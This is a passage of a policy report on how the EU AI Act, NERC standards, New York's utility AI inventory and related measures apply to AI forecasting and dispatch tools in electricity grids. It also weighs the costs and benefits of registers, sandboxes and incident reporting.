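The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, reserves its main obligations for "high-risk" systems. In electricity, this category covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the supply. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released on 19 May, explains how the European Commission would interpret the category.

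Most of the forecasting in this report would fall outside it. The European Commission, in its examples, excludes a program that forecasts demand to optimise the grid, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes a program that warns a control centre of likely outages, because the operator decides what to do and other precautions remain in place.

One example is a program that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes, under human supervision. The Commission accepts that a fault could mislead operators and traders, lead to poor dispatch, and affect grid stability and the electricity supply. It still does not consider the program high-risk, because the program would not cause the harm directly. But bad forecasts normally cause shortages indirectly, through their effect on unit commitment and dispatch.

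The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. The Commission similarly gives the example of AI that detects heavy vehicles on weak bridges, which it compares to an emergency button. Read literally, the description could exclude dispatch software, because the grid can't run without it. Heymann and colleagues interpret the category more broadly, as roughly the automated tools that use live data and could cause widespread harm. That would include two of their six applications, the security check and automatic control.

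The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark. The Act also has a "filter" that can exempt systems in the listed areas. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines*, companies that use the filter still have to assess, register and monitor the system. A forecast that was never a safety component would not need the filter, so those duties would probably not apply to it either.

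Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system used in electricity supply has to manage risks, document the system, keep logs and allow for human oversight. For this category, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance without an outside certifier. National authorities can investigate afterwards.

These obligations do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for safety components in electricity supply will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. European standards bodies had published one of the necessary standards by October 2026 and were still writing the others.

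Companies that install a tool before the deadline may avoid the rules for years. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that high-risk systems already in use by 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It may be hard to decide when repeated retraining amounts to a significant change, because a model could keep the same design while its forecasts gradually become very different from those the company first tested.

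### North American standards and international guidance

NERC's mandatory standards for running the grid apply whatever software a company uses. Transmission operators must assess the state of their network at least every 30 minutes and have procedures for dealing with poor data. They also need a separate monitor that warns staff if the alarm software fails, which FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003. Certified operators remain responsible for the grid, and reserve requirements apply whether the amount came from a person or a model.

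The cybersecurity standards cover equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. They would clearly cover a machine-learning program that controls substations, but may not cover one that makes day-ahead forecasts, because the effects of a forecast take hours to appear. For the most important control systems, companies must also authorise and test software changes and manage risks from suppliers.

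The standards do not set a minimum accuracy for AI forecasts in extreme weather or require testing them on conditions missing from their training data. It is also unclear whether retraining a model counts as a software change if the program around it stays the same. Companies must report serious cyberattacks within an hour and large losses of customer load within a day or so. But if an error in an AI forecast used up nearly all the reserve and no customers lost power, the operator would probably not have to report the error to anyone.

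In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several partner countries published guidance that fills some of the gaps in oversight, but only as advice. It is for operators of operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to understand the risks that AI adds, use it only where there is a good case for it, test and govern it, keep people able to oversee it, and build in ways for it to fail safely. This advice would suit a dispatch tool well. However, the guidance does not specify how many storms to test a forecast on or how much reserve to keep in case the forecast is wrong, so each company still has to decide.

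### New York's inventory

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. Utilities will then report twice a year, and the commission will use the information to decide what further rules it needs (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026).

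The order defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people. This definition covers the demand forecasts that the European draft leaves out of its high-risk category. The commission already knows of AI that predicts outages and electricity use. Its concerns include wrong settings, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said some uses may benefit New Yorkers overall but carry risks.

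The inventory will not cover the whole chain from forecast to dispatch, because the order applies to utilities, while the New York Independent System Operator, a separate, federally regulated organisation, dispatches the state's power plants. A utility could list a sound local forecast without knowing how it affects the state-wide schedule. To find out whether such a forecast causes problems in that schedule, state and federal regulators would have to compare their information.

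Connecticut may conduct a similar review. Its attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator for one in October 2026. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that they requested details of each system, its level of human oversight and its outside suppliers. Information on suppliers is especially useful because it could show whether several utilities depend on the same one.

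### Registers, sandboxes and incident reports

A basic register is inexpensive. If 600 companies each listed ten tools and spent two hours on each entry, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about seven people working for a year. Full compliance with high-risk rules costs far more. Heymann and colleagues cite a study of Austria, Greece and Switzerland that put the electricity industry's cost at up to €200 million per country. If a national blackout cost €4 billion, the rules would have to reduce its probability by five percentage points to justify spending €200 million on blackout prevention alone. That is a lot to expect from AI rules when no major blackout investigation described so far has blamed an AI program.

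A register is useful only if it is reasonably complete. Heymann and colleagues warn that companies have a reason not to declare risky tools, and that some may not know all the tools their departments use. Random checks would help, but the auditor would need to choose tools from purchasing and software records, because a sample taken from the register cannot reveal a missing entry. If a company left 10% of its tools off the register, an auditor who traced 20 tools chosen at random from those records would have an 88% chance of finding at least one omission.

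Publishing every detail would be a mistake because an attacker could use a list of models, suppliers and data sources to decide what to alter. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring high-risk infrastructure systems to be registered nationally instead of in the public EU database. A regulator could keep the technical entries confidential and publish totals, such as how many utilities rely on one supplier. This would inform customers about concentrations of risk without revealing specific servers to attackers.

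If a better forecast would save customers £30 million a year, the sum claimed for NESO's solar forecasts, waiting a year for approval would cost them that amount. The delay could also make the grid less reliable if the old forecast is worse in bad weather. Requiring prior approval for every forecasting update would therefore be excessive, particularly when models need frequent retraining. The case for prior approval is stronger when a tool will act without human review, or when an operator wants to reduce reserves because of it.

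Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, could shorten the wait. EU countries should each have at least one for AI by 2 August 2027. A sandbox for the grid could give small utilities the kind of testing that large ones do themselves. It could also run several companies' tools together on the same simulated storm, which would test for interactions that separate reviews miss, provided the companies shared their real settings. Tools that did well in a sandbox would still need monitoring, because the simulation might leave out the condition that later causes trouble.

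Incident reports would probably add the most information for the least money, if they included near misses. Operators with similar software could have used the details of ERCOT's faulty dispatch data to check their own systems. A useful report would include the tool's version, its inputs and output, the reserve at the time, and whether a person or another program caught the error. Companies may hesitate to describe mistakes that could lead to penalties or lawsuits. It would be easier to learn from forecasts that failed when there was enough reserve to cover them if companies could report near misses confidentially, while still facing the normal penalties for hiding an outage.
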